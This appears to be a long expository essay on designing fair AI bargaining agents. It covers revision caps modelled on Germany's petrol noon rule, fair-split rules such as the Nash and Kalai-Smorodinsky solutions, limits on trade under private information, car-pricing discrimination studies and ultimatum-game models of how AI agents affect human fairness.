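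### Why a seller may open higher under a cap

A seller who can't raise a price later has a reason to start high and come down. Suppose a laptop seller's agent can raise its price only on Mondays but can cut it at any time. On Monday a laptop costs the seller €400, and on Wednesday the wholesaler might raise that cost to €420 for the rest of the week. The agent chooses between €450 and €460, the prices that would split the gain evenly with a buyer willing to pay up to €500 at the lower and higher cost, respectively. Each day ten buyers would pay €450, and eight of them would also pay €460.

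A price of €450 earns more while the cost is €400 (€500 a day against €480), but a price of €460 earns more if the cost is €420 (€320 a day against €300). Without a cap on revisions, the agent charges €450 on Monday and Tuesday and moves to €460 only if the cost rises.

Under the cap, the agent has to decide on Monday. If it opens at €460, it loses €20 a day for two days. If the cost then rises, the agent earns €20 a day more for five days than it would have at €450. If the cost stays the same, the agent drops to €450 and has lost €40. Opening high pays if the chance of a cost rise is above 40 percent.

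The table compares the average price over the week, including a version in which the agent may not cut its price during the week either:

| Chance that the cost rises | No cap | Increases only on Monday, cuts at any time | No changes until next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | €452.10 | €450.00 | €450.00 |
| 50 percent | €453.60 | €456.40 | €450.00 |
| 80 percent | €455.70 | €458.60 | €460.00 |

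When the chance of a cost rise is 30 percent, the one-way cap saves buyers about €2 on average, because the seller opens at €450 and absorbs any rise. At 50 percent, the cap costs buyers almost €3 on average. The freedom to cut prices lets the seller open high with little risk, because it can drop the extra €10 as soon as it proves unnecessary. If the agent has to keep its Monday price all week, the seller gains by opening high only when the chance of a cost rise is above 70 percent, but buyers then pay €460 even in weeks when the cost stays at €400.

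These figures depend on there being only two prices. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, let a single seller choose any price in a two-period model of the German rule. There the cost is fixed and the uncertainty is about demand. Let p_L and p_H be the seller's best prices when demand is low and high, and let γ be the chance of high demand in the second period. A seller who starts with low demand then usually opens at

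p₁ = (p_L + γ · p_H) / (1 + γ)

Suppose a laptop costs the seller €400, and no buyer will pay more than €440 when demand is low or €560 when it is high. The seller's best prices are then €420 and €480. If the chance of high demand later is one in four, the seller opens at €432 when demand is low, €12 more than without the rule. The expected average price doesn't change, because buyers pay less if demand later turns out to be high. Denter shows that buyers as a group gain.

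The result is worse for buyers if high demand is likely and far above low demand. With a 60 percent chance of high demand in each period, the seller opens at €480 regardless of demand. The expected average price rises from €456 to €468, and when demand is low in the first period, nobody buys. Denter adds that a longer wait for the next permitted increase would probably strengthen the incentive to open high.

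German stations seem to have behaved this way when they knew their costs were about to rise. The end of a temporary fuel tax cut on 30 June added 16.7 cents a litre. Petrol prices rose by only 9.6 cents from 30 June to 1 July, but by 16.9 cents from 28 June to 1 July. The Bundeskartellamt takes this as a sign that stations brought part of the increase forward because of the noon rule. A station that waited until the tax went up would have had to keep its old price until noon that day.

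This doesn't prove that precaution caused the whole rise in petrol margins in April. Jung and colleagues mention that predictable price changes may also make it easier for stations to keep prices high without any agreement.

### When sellers adapt at different speeds

The case for caps is stronger where some sellers can reprice much faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

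Brown and MacKay argue that a slow retailer gains little from cutting its price if a fast rival will undercut it within the hour. The slow retailer therefore keeps its price high, which lets the fast rival attract customers with a smaller discount. Both charge more than they would if they set their prices at the same time, even though they haven't colluded. In a model fitted to these retailers, this kind of competition raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4 percent.

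In a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown described two possible remedies. Regulators could restrict how sellers' software uses rivals' prices, or they could make all sellers change prices at the same frequency, such as once a day. The economists said both remedies have costs and need more research.

A common timetable is easier to enforce than a restriction on using rivals' prices, because an inspector needs to know only when each price changed. Enforcing the restriction would mean examining every seller's software. But the restriction would let sellers react to their own costs at once, so they would have no reason to build a buffer into their prices. A common timetable may also help sellers coordinate. German petrol stations all follow the same timetable, and their margins still rose.

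This suggests that a cap on how often AI agents revise their terms should cover every seller in a market. If only one firm slows its agents, it ends up in the position of the weekly retailers, and prices may rise across the market.

### How far the comparison with petrol stations goes

Unlike a petrol station, which posts one price for everybody, a bargaining agent can offer each buyer different terms, so it is hard to say when its terms have worsened. If Monday's buyer paid €440 and the agent quotes Tuesday's buyer €455, the agent may have become tougher, or the second buyer may have bargained less well.

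A designer therefore has to limit the frequency of changes to the settings behind the offers, such as the opening price, the lowest acceptable price and how many euros the agent concedes for each euro the buyer moves. In a language model, some of these settings are only tendencies, which the designer can measure by replaying the same conversations before and after each change.

Brown and MacKay's result depends on sellers competing with each other, so it doesn't apply directly to a buyer who deals with a single agent. The buffer problem is more likely to apply, since Denter's model and the laptop example each have only one seller. Within a single conversation, a one-way limit may change little, because a seller who haggles normally starts high and comes down anyway. The limit's effect on opening prices matters more when the limit applies from one buyer to the next.

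In repeated bargaining, higher opening demands can also shift the convention. In the earlier model with demands of €40 and €60, humans end up with €60 if 40 percent of humans and 30 percent of agents open by demanding €60. If a cap on revisions raises the agents' share to 60 percent, humans get €60 only when agents adapt more than about 15 times as fast as they do, but the cap also slows the agents' adaptation. A designer who tests the cap using only opening demands from before it was introduced would miss this effect.

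### Choosing the interval, the direction and the exceptions

The interval should first suit the people who bargain. If most laptop buyers take ten days from their first quote to a purchase, a weekly timetable will change the terms for many of them before they buy, so two weeks is a better starting point. The designer then needs to check how often the seller's costs change in that time. If the agent in the laptop example could raise its price only every second Monday, and the cost might again rise on the first Wednesday, opening with a high price would be worthwhile once the chance of a cost rise exceeded 17 percent, instead of 40 percent. In that case, it is better to allow an exception for costs than to shorten the interval until buyers can no longer plan.

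A one-way limit is a sensible default where costs are stable, since people still benefit from price cuts. Where costs often rise, the designer should also simulate a full freeze using the seller's real cost history. A freeze discourages high opening prices, but it delays the benefit of falling costs and can force the seller to sell at a loss after a large cost increase.

An exception for cost shocks can remove the reason for a buffer. The rule might let the agent immediately pass on half of any rise in the wholesale price. A €20 rise would then allow a move from €450 to €460, which keeps the split even, so the agent could safely open at €450. The exception should use a figure that the seller can't influence and should require the agent to pass on falls in the same proportion. It also needs a threshold, or small cost changes would let the agent reprice every day.

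The draft German price ceiling offers a model for the cost figure. It would generally add a fixed margin and value-added tax to the wholesale prices of the last three days in the most expensive of eleven depot regions. The draft makes exceptions for very sharp movements in wholesale prices.

Feldhoff reports in *Spritpreisdeckel ab Januar* that, under an earlier draft, the ceiling would have applied only if German price rises had exceeded the average in other EU countries by more than five percentage points for three weeks in a row. Experts calculated that this would not have happened once in 2026. If a cost exception had such a high threshold, sellers would worry about rising costs as much as if they had no exception. The designer can avoid this by testing the proposed rule on a few years of past data.

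Increases should be permitted at a time when few people are forced to buy, and that time should coincide with scheduled cost changes such as a new tax. The best time is not obvious. Before the German rule passed, some experts preferred 11 a.m. or the evening to noon, and *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) studies the question with a model of competing stations. According to Jeromin, another proposal was to divide the country in two so that the government could assess the rule quickly. A regulator of AI agents should similarly start the cap in some markets before others, which would provide the comparison group that Jung and colleagues lacked.

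### Signs that a cap is failing

The pilot's two measures, the buyers' share of the surplus and the number of failed negotiations, can show that something is wrong but not what. More specific signs can help the designer find the cause:

| Sign | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Prices jump at each permitted time and then drift down | The seller is building in a buffer | Add a cost exception or test a full freeze |
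| Prices rise just before a scheduled cost increase | The seller can't react when the cost changes | Move the permitted time to the date of the cost change |
| People who can't wait pay much more than others | Increases have become larger and fall at one time | Limit the size of each increase |
| The agent is often unavailable when its terms are good | The seller is avoiding its least profitable hours | Require the same availability at all times |
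| Opening prices stay the same but final prices rise | The agent concedes less during conversations | Extend the cap to concessions |
| Most increases use the cost exception | The threshold is too low | Raise it and run it on past data again |

The sign about availability comes from the German case. Justus Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, said in September that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins, for example at night.

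Before starting, the designer should decide what result would end the cap and when to check for it. Checking too early can mislead. For example, the estimated rise in German petrol margins fell from about 8 cents to less than 6 within two weeks. A cap on agents that sell laptops may need several months before the check, because people rarely buy laptops. If buyers' share is still lower than in the uncapped markets by then, and neither an exception nor a different interval has helped, the designer should remove the cap.

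## Choosing a fair split and counting what it costs

A revision cap controls how an agent's terms change, but the seller still chooses them. A fixed-split rule sets the terms instead, so its designer needs a definition of a fair division. Economists have several definitions, and they differ most when one side has a much better fallback than the other. People also need protection most in those cases.

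### Four ways to divide €100

In the laptop example, the buyer would pay up to €500. Suppose the seller can return the laptop to the wholesaler for €400, so there is €100 to divide. If the buyer has no other seller to buy from, her fallback is €0. If another customer offers the seller €440, the agent's fallback is €40, because the seller could get €40 of the €100 without her.

*Equal division of the money* ignores both fallbacks. If M is the money at stake, each side gets M / 2, here €50, and the agent needs to know only M. The rule reflects the view that both sides have the same claim to the money, however good their alternatives are, because the deal needs them both.

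The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the division that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_h − d_h) · (u_a − d_a)

Here u_h and u_a are the *utilities* of the human and the agent's principal, meaning how much each values what it gets, and d_h and d_a are the utilities of their fallbacks. If both sides value every euro equally, each gets its fallback plus half of the surplus. To apply the rule, the agent must know both fallbacks and how each side values money. The rule is based on the idea that each side already owns its fallback before bargaining starts, so it is fair to divide only the rest.

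Nash derived the formula from four conditions, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) also uses to compare rules for AI agents. The division should leave no money unclaimed and treat the two sides alike. It should also stay the same if the units of utility change or if an option that nobody chose disappears.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. They required instead that nobody should lose when there is more to share. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for:

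(u_h − d_h) / (u_a − d_a) = (m_h − d_h) / (m_a − d_a)

Here m_h and m_a are the most that each side could get while the other still receives its fallback, so the agent also needs to know both values. Under this rule, a side that could get more deserves more.

A *fixed posted price* p is the simplest of the four. If they trade, the buyer gains her limit minus p and the seller gains p minus its floor, but either may refuse. The agent needs no information about this buyer, though whoever chose p needed a rough idea of what people would pay. All buyers face the same price, but how much they gain depends on who set it.

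The table compares the four rules, with the human's share first and a posted price of €450:

| Situation | Equal division | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks are 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| The agent's fallback is 40 | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 |
| The agent's fallback is 60 | No deal | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 | No deal |
| Both fallbacks are 0 and the human is risk averse | 50 / 50 | 33.3 / 66.7 | 38.2 / 61.8 | 50 / 50 |
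| Both fallbacks are 0 and the buyer would pay only €480 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 30 / 50 |

### How a fair rule can keep a weak side weak

When the seller has another customer at €440 and both sides value every euro equally, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both set the price at €470, an even split of the surplus. A regulator who requires "a recognised fair division" could therefore end up with agents that give a person a worse price because their fallback is weak.

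Equal division prevents this, but it can make deals fail. If the other customer offers €460, the seller won't accept €450 from the buyer, even though the buyer would have paid up to €500. They lose a deal worth €40, of which the Nash solution would have given the buyer €20.

Fear of losing the deal can also lower a person's share. In the fourth row, the buyer's utility is the square root of the money she gets, so the first €25 is worth half as much to her as the whole €100. The Nash product is then √x · (100 − x), which is largest when x is 33.3. Once she has a third of the money, another euro adds so little to her utility that the product is larger if the seller gets it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her €38.2, which gives each side 61.8 percent of its highest possible utility. Since people with fewer assets tend to be more risk averse, both rules would tend to give poorer buyers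 less. Under either rule, an agent that could detect nervousness in a buyer's messages would have a principled reason to charge her more.

Stastny and colleagues also list two rules that compare the sides' utilities directly. The utilitarian rule maximises their sum, and the egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Both depend on how the designer converts one side's utility into the other's. If €100 counts as 10 units for the risk-averse buyer and 100 for the seller, the utilitarian rule gives her 25 cents and the egalitarian rule about €90. If €100 counts as 100 units for both, the rules give her €25 and €38. Her behaviour in the negotiation can't show which scale is right, so a designer who uses either rule has to choose the scale, and that choice determines the split.

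A seller could exploit a loophole in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and both sides value every euro equally, and the seller forbids its agent to go below €450. An even split is still possible, but the buyer can now gain at most €50 while the seller can still gain €100, so the formula gives the buyer only €33.3. Under the Nash solution, the buyer would still get €50, because the prohibition removes only options that the Nash formula would not have selected.

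### What private limits cost

All of these calculations assume that the agent knows both sides' limits, but usually each side knows only its own. Suppose the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between €400 and €500. This is the standard textbook case of values uniform between 0 and 1, converted into euros.

In half of all meetings the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and the gap in those meetings averages €33.33, a third of the range. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average surplus per meeting would be €16.67. With a fixed price of €450, a sale requires a buyer's limit above €450 and a seller's limit below it, which happens in a quarter of meetings. In those meetings the limits average €475 and €425, so the average surplus is €50. Averaged over all meetings, the surplus is €12.50, or 75 percent of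 the possible €16.67. The missing 25 percent comes from pairs such as a buyer at €490 and a seller at €460, who could both gain from a sale at a price between their limits but not at €450.

Asking both sides for their limits and setting the price halfway between gives each side a reason to lie, because each report affects the price. If a buyer with a limit of €500 meets a seller who truthfully reports €400, she pays €450 if she is honest and €430 if she claims that her limit is €460. Against honest sellers with various limits, honesty earns her €25 on average, while claiming a limit of €467 earns her €33, even though she loses some deals. With a fixed price, she can only accept or refuse, so a false answer means that she either buys the laptop for more than it is worth to her or misses a deal that she wanted.

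Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out what happens when both sides shade their reports in this way. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, restate the result for values v between 0 and 1, where the seller proposes ⅔v + ¼ and the buyer ⅔v + 1/12. A seller with a floor of €430 therefore asks for €445, a buyer with a limit of €450 offers about €442, and they miss a deal worth €20. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least €25 above the seller's floor. This procedure captures about 84 percent of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary bargaining procedure does better in this case without outside money. A fixed price captures eight ninths as much as this procedure.

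They also explain why 100 percent is unattainable. A buyer with a high limit can pretend to have a lower one, so a procedure that relies on honest reports has to leave her at least as much as she would gain by pretending. The same is true for the seller. For every worthwhile sale to take place, these rewards would have to total more than the sales create. In the laptop market, an outsider would have to cover the shortfall by adding at least €16.67 per meeting, as much as perfect trade would generate.

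The theorem applies when the range of sellers' minimum prices overlaps the range of buyers' maximum prices. If every seller would accept €430 and every buyer would pay €450, the ranges don't overlap, and no deals are lost at a fixed price of €440.

The total matters less for protecting people than who gets it. An agent that has run thousands of sales can learn the most profitable exaggeration, while a first-time buyer may simply tell the truth. The following averages per meeting come from the same assumptions:

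| Rule and behaviour | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split with both limits known | €8.33 | €8.33 | 100% |
| Halfway between reports, both sides shade | €7.03 | €7.03 | 84% |
| Halfway between reports, only the seller shades | €3.70 | €11.11 | 89% |
| Fixed price of €450 | €6.25 | €6.25 | 75% |
| Seller posts its own most profitable price | €4.17 | €8.33 | 75% |

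When only the seller shades, fewer sales fail than when both do, but the honest buyer gets a quarter of the gains under a rule that appears to split them evenly. She does better with a price of €450, although the total gain is smaller. In the last row, the seller knows its floor and posts a price halfway between that floor and €500. The total gain is the same as with a price of €450, but the seller gets two thirds of it. A posted price stops people from losing by being honest, but it gives them an equal share only if someone other than the seller sets it.

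### How accurate a fixed price has to be

A somewhat inaccurate price reduces the total gains only a little. In the same market, a price of €460 captures 72 percent of the possible gains, and a price of €480 captures 48 percent. For other markets, McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the share of possible gains a price captures is at least the proportion of sellers who would accept it or the proportion of buyers who would, whichever is smaller. So a price between the median seller's floor and the median buyer's limit captures at least half of the possible gains.

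*Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) proves that, without such a condition, the share of the optimal gain that a fixed price captures can become arbitrarily small as the range of possible values grows. This gives a designer a reason to set separate prices for different kinds of laptop.

A cleverer procedure would not remove the problem. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) describes Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem that a fixed price is essentially the only voluntary rule under which honesty is always each side's best choice and everything the buyer pays goes to the seller. The price may be random, but neither side's report can influence it. According to *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025), letting an intermediary keep part of the money doesn't increase the gains from trade.

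### When two fair agents disagree

If the buyer has an agent too, the two agents may follow different definitions of fairness. Suppose the seller really has another customer willing to pay €440. The seller's agent follows the Nash solution and insists on €470, while the buyer's agent follows equal division and insists on €450. Each can defend its demand as fair, but they fail to agree and lose the €60 surplus.

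Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and illustrate it with a game in which two players gain only if they choose the same option. One option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. A utilitarian would choose the first because it has the larger sum, while an egalitarian would choose the second because it is better for the worse-off player. A follower of Nash, who maximizes the product of the payoffs, would toss a coin between the two options. The coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

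Simple learning agents trained separately and then played together. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually cooperated. In games with several, they did slightly worse if they shared a definition of fairness and much worse if they didn't.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable definitions. If an agent saw the other side following a different definition from the list, it picked again at random instead of treating the difference as cheating. In the two-option game, coordination failed only if the agents' lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two definitions always ends up with the one it likes less when it meets an agent that accepts only that one. In the laptop sale, a seller's flexible agent would settle at €450 and a buyer's flexible agent at €470.

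One objection is that the agents in the experiments knew each other's payoffs, which removes the hardest part of a real negotiation. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic. A buyer's agent can't tell whether a seller that demands €470 has a different idea of fairness or has invented the customer at €440. If the buyer's agent accommodates every definition of fairness that depends on fallbacks, it will also accept every false claim about them. It is safer to list only definitions that the agent can check, such as one based on a published price.

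### What happened when car dealers stopped haggling

New-car sales are a useful comparison because dealers bargain every day and most buyers rarely do. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent pairs of testers to 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. One tester in each pair was a white man and the other was a Black man, a Black woman or a white woman. The testers were similar in age, education and dress, and followed the same bargaining script.

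The dealers' final offers would have earned them an average profit of $564 from white men. Their final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher, and those to Black women about $410 higher. Offers to white women were $92 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 43.5 percent of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man was lower than the final offer to the other buyer. Everyone followed the same script, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gaps. Ayres and Siegelman think dealers were at least partly guessing how much each buyer would pay, though the data did not strongly support any single explanation.

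Actual sales show smaller gaps. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2001) studied about 670,000 purchases and found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid around 2 percent more, almost $500 on an average car. Differences in income, education and search costs explained about 65 percent of the gap. The gap nearly vanished among buyers who had requested a quote through Autobytel.com, even though dealers could often guess their ethnicity from their names and addresses. Scott Morton and colleagues therefore doubt that dealers based prices on race itself.

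Autobytel provides only partial evidence for fixed prices. It encouraged dealers to quote a fixed price, but in a survey only 42 percent of dealers said that their first price left no room for negotiation. The website also gave buyers information about dealers' costs and made it harder for salespeople to judge buyers by their clothes or body language.

Chandra, Gulati and Sallee (2017), in *Who Loses When Prices Are Negotiated?*, used 9.5 million American car sales to examine why earlier studies disagreed about whether women pay more. Among buyers over 50, women paid more than men, but there was almost no difference among those under 35. For the same version of a car in the same state, the dealer's margin was almost $1,200 higher at the 75th percentile than at the 25th, a gap about as large as the average margin. Chandra and colleagues point out that a buyer may pay more because she bargains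 poorly or because she has worse alternatives. A single price for everyone protects her in both cases, at least relative to the dealer's other customers.

A fixed price doesn't necessarily make a car cheaper. *The competitive implications of a "no-haggle" pricing strategy when others negotiate* (Zeng, Dasgupta and Weinberg, 2016) found that when Toyota Canada introduced fixed prices, family car prices rose both at Toyota and at its closest rival, which still negotiated. Entry-level car prices stayed the same and sales of those cars increased. Toyota set its own prices, as the seller does in the last row of the table of gains.

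Fixed prices can also reduce the number of deals. In October 2024 a large Chinese carmaker set a single price of 99,800 yuan for one model while its dealers kept negotiating the prices of its other models. *Selling the Haggle* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sales of the fixed-price model fell by 11.8 percent the following month, even though 79 percent of dealers had previously charged more for it on average. Call records suggest that salespeople steered customers toward models they could still discount. Some customers may also have needed a larger discount than the fixed price gave them, and the study could not fully separate the two explanations.

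The operator of a seller's AI agent may train it to close profitable deals. If a fixed-price rule covers only some laptops, the agent may then learn to recommend the others. The designer should therefore apply the rule to every product a buyer might choose instead.

The rule should also cover charges other than the price. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which Black and Hispanic buyers paid about $50 more over five years in dealer markups on car loans. An agent with a fixed laptop price could make up the difference by charging more for delivery or a warranty.

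Huang (2020) notes in *When to haggle, when to hold firm?* that many of the largest car chains have voluntarily adopted no-haggle prices. For other dealers, the buyers who most need protection may be the most profitable. Ayres and Siegelman mention that some dealerships may earn up to half their profits from a tenth of their sales.

### Choosing a rule and deciding when it should give way

The designer should start with what she can verify about the two sides' limits. If she can verify neither limit, a fixed price is the safest choice. She can estimate that price from sales by many sellers, so that no single firm can move it much. She can then run a trial to check that at least half of buyers and at least half of sellers would accept it.

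Often she can verify the seller's floor, for example from wholesale invoices, but not the buyer's limit. She can then set the price based on the floor. Suppose the floor is €400 and buyers' limits are spread evenly between €400 and €500. A price of €450, halfway between the floor and the highest limit, earns the seller €25 on average but buyers only €12.50, because half of the buyers have limits below it. At €433, each side gains about €22. If the price is always a third of the way from the verified floor to €500, each side gains an average of €7.41 per meeting across all floors. The buyer does better than with a fixed price of €450 or a price halfway between the two reports.

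If both limits are known, the choice between equal division and the Nash solution depends on the two sides' fallbacks. When these are similar, the two rules give similar results, and equal division is easier to explain. When the agent's fallback is better than the buyer's, equal division protects the buyer if the agent's fallback is worth less than half of the money at stake, but the deal fails if it is worth more.

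The designer therefore needs to know how often the agent's fallback is that good. Suppose it is €60 in one sale out of ten and €40 in the rest. Over 100 sales, buyers gain a total of €4,500 under equal division, although ten of them get no laptop, and €2,900 under the Nash solution. The two totals would be equal only if half of all sales had the higher fallback.

An exception can save most of the lost deals. If the seller proves it has another offer at €460, the agent may charge the buyer €461 instead of €450. In the same 100 sales, buyers would get €4,890 and nobody would go without a laptop. The proof has to be something the seller can't produce at will, such as a binding offer from a customer with no connection to the firm. Without proof, the agent should keep to €450 and accept that some deals will fail, because otherwise every seller would claim to have a customer at €460.

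The rule should also let the agent go below the fixed price when the human buyer has the better fallback. If she finds the same laptop elsewhere for €430, she will leave an agent that insists on €450. Matching the other offer would cost her nothing and earn the seller up to €30.

The designer still has to make the agent follow the rule. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably make a model bargain fairly, so software should enforce the limits each time the model acts. In one study it cites, training a negotiator to maximise its reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, but in another, a carefully ordered training programme nearly restored it. If the rule is as simple as a price formula, separate software can check each offer against it before the agent sends the offer. This check takes little computation and doesn't depend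 on how well the training worked.

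## Deciding whether fair agents should make offers or refuse them

Either the seller's agent or the buyer's agent can follow a fixed-split rule. A seller's agent could offer every buyer half of the surplus, or a buyer's agent could refuse any price that leaves her with less than half. Both rules aim for an even split, but they affect the rest of the market differently. A buyer who receives a fair offer has no new reason to hold out against other sellers, while a seller whose low offer is refused loses money and so has a reason to offer more next time.

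### The ultimatum game

Economists study this kind of bargaining with the *ultimatum game*, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses it. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. If the two play once and care only about money, the receiver should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible.

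Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, reports that offers typically average about 40 percent and that receivers usually refuse offers far from an equal split. These refusals influence what proposers offer. In one experiment, the most common last-round offer in the United States, Yugoslavia and Israel was also the one that earned proposers the most, given how often receivers refused lower offers.

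### A market with 100 people in each role

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never switch roles. Proposers offer either half of the money or a tenth of it. Receivers either accept both offers or insist on half. With the €100 laptop surplus, the payoffs are as follows (the proposer's gain comes first):

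| | Receiver insists on €50 | Receiver accepts €10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers €50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Proposer offers €10** | 0, 0 | 90, 10 |

People in the model learn by copying. From time to time, a person compares her average earnings with those of someone in the same role, who may be a human or an agent. She adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

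Here π is average earnings as a fraction of the money, and β is how strongly people respond to differences in earnings. If one strategy earns €90 and another €50, people who compare them choose the better one 51 percent of the time when β is 0.1, and practically always when β is 100. Very rarely, someone tries a strategy at random. Song and colleagues calculated which strategies people would follow most of the time in the long run, with different kinds of agent added:

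| Agents added | People copy weakly (β = 0.1) | People copy strongly (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any offer below €50 | One makes both roles fair | About 58 make both roles fair |
| Always offer €50 | One makes proposers fair, receivers only partly | No effect |
| Offer the least each person accepts | One makes full fairness more likely | About 8 make both roles fair |

### Why refusing works better than offering

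Agents that always offer €50 fail under strong copying because they pay every receiver the same. A receiver who meets one gets €50 whether or not she would have accepted €10, so she gains nothing by refusing low offers and loses €10 each time she refuses one. Receivers therefore keep accepting €10. Human proposers who offer €10 earn €90 while the fair agents earn €50, so people who copy success won't copy the agents.

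Refusing agents reduce what a low offer earns. If all 100 humans accept €10 and *M* agents refuse it, a low offer earns €90 · 100 / (100 + *M*) on average. With 58 agents, the figure from the long-run calculation, that is about €57, still more than the €50 from a fair offer. A low offer earns less than a fair one only when there are more than 80 agents, so a designer who wants fair offers to earn more from the start should plan for more than 80.

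Fewer agents are needed if some people already refuse low offers. A proposer earns more by offering €50 than €10 once more than four in nine receivers, human or agent, refuse €10. If 30 of the 100 humans refuse it, adding 27 agents is enough. If sellers offer €40 instead of €10, as in the earlier laptop market, they earn less than they would by offering €50 once more than one receiver in six refuses. Reaching that share would take 21 agents added to 100 people who accept everything.

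However, refusing €40 costs a buyer four times as much as refusing €10, so people are less likely to join in. This fits another result from Song and colleagues, who found that fairness was less common when the low offer was larger.

A single agent is enough under weak copying for a different reason. When β is 0.1, earnings influence people so little that strategies spread mostly by chance, and an agent that never changes keeps its strategy in circulation. Suppose all proposers are already fair, so both kinds of receiver earn €50. Without agents, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone will eventually copy a single person who starts refusing low offers. One refusing agent raises that chance to about 19 percent. It also lowers the chance that everyone will eventually copy a single person who accepts €10, from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

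This effect comes more from imitation than from bargaining, since people copy the agent mainly because it is present. Laptop buyers rarely see how other buyers' software behaves, so a designer shouldn't expect one agent to change a market.

Song and colleagues also combined the two kinds of agent. When copying was strongest, agents that offered €50 could replace some of those that refused, but the total needed stayed at 58 (for example, 20 that refused and 38 that offered). Of the many combinations of payoffs, copying strengths and numbers of agents, about 88 percent ended in almost complete fairness and about 10 percent ended mainly in unfairness.

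### An agent that offers the least each person will accept

Song and colleagues' third design predicts what each receiver will accept. It offers €50 to people who would refuse anything less and €10 to everyone else. This gives people a reason to refuse low offers, which explains why fewer agents are needed. The design was less reliable, though, producing almost complete fairness in only about 50 percent of the combinations tested. That figure is not quite comparable with the 88 percent, because the earlier combinations included up to 100 agents on each side.

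Like the figure of 58, the figure of 8 doesn't mean that people immediately gain by changing their behaviour. If all the humans offer €10 and there are eight of these agents, a receiver who holds out earns €3.70 on average, while one who accepts everything earns €10. Holding out earns more only when there are more than 25 agents.

People who don't hold out get very little from this design. Suppose there are 30 such agents and 100 human proposers, and the humans all offer €10. A timid receiver gets €10 from all 130 proposers. If the 30 agents had offered €50 to everyone, she would have averaged about €19 per proposer. A receiver who holds out averages €11.54, but she gets no deal from 100 of the 130.

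It is hard to say that an agent protects people if it gives €50 to those who would otherwise walk away and €10 to the rest. A seller who cared only about profit and could read people's limits would make exactly the same offers, so an inspector who examined them couldn't tell the two agents apart. Timid people benefit only later, if they learn to hold out or if human sellers become fairer, and a buyer who needs a laptop by Monday can't risk refusing an offer in order to learn.

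A minimum offer would help timid buyers but slow the spread of fairness. If the agents never offered less than €30, these buyers would get three times as much from them. People would then gain less by holding out, so it would take 50 agents instead of 25 to make holding out worthwhile.

### When people are fair to machines but not to each other

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, let everyone play both roles and choose any offer and any minimum between nothing and half. In their main example, about one encounter in ten is with an agent. When an agent receives an offer *p*, it accepts with probability

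f(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ(p_c − p)))

Here p_c is the offer that agents accept half the time, and θ sets how sharply acceptance rises around that point. If p_c is 0.25 and θ is 100, agents almost never accept €20 and almost always accept €30. When an agent makes an offer, it estimates the least that the person would accept and offers that amount, so people earn more from agents by demanding more.

With these values, the market can settle in three ways:

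| Outcome | What people offer | The least they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness spreads | About €27 | About €27 |
| Fairness fails to spread | €0 | €0 |
| People are fair only to machines | About €29 | €50 |

"Fairness" here means a level near the agents' threshold, which may be far below an even split. The third outcome occurs because agents match people's demands. Once people demand more than other people offer, every deal between people fails and they earn money only from agents. People then settle on offering about €29, which earns them the most from agents, and demand as much as they can. Nobody gains by raising an offer from €29 to €30, because other people still refuse it.

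The agents' threshold, p_c, determines which of these outcomes can occur. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that all three are possible when p_c is 0.25, but only the first two are possible when it is 0.5. At the higher threshold, the offer that works best with agents reaches €50, which other people also accept.

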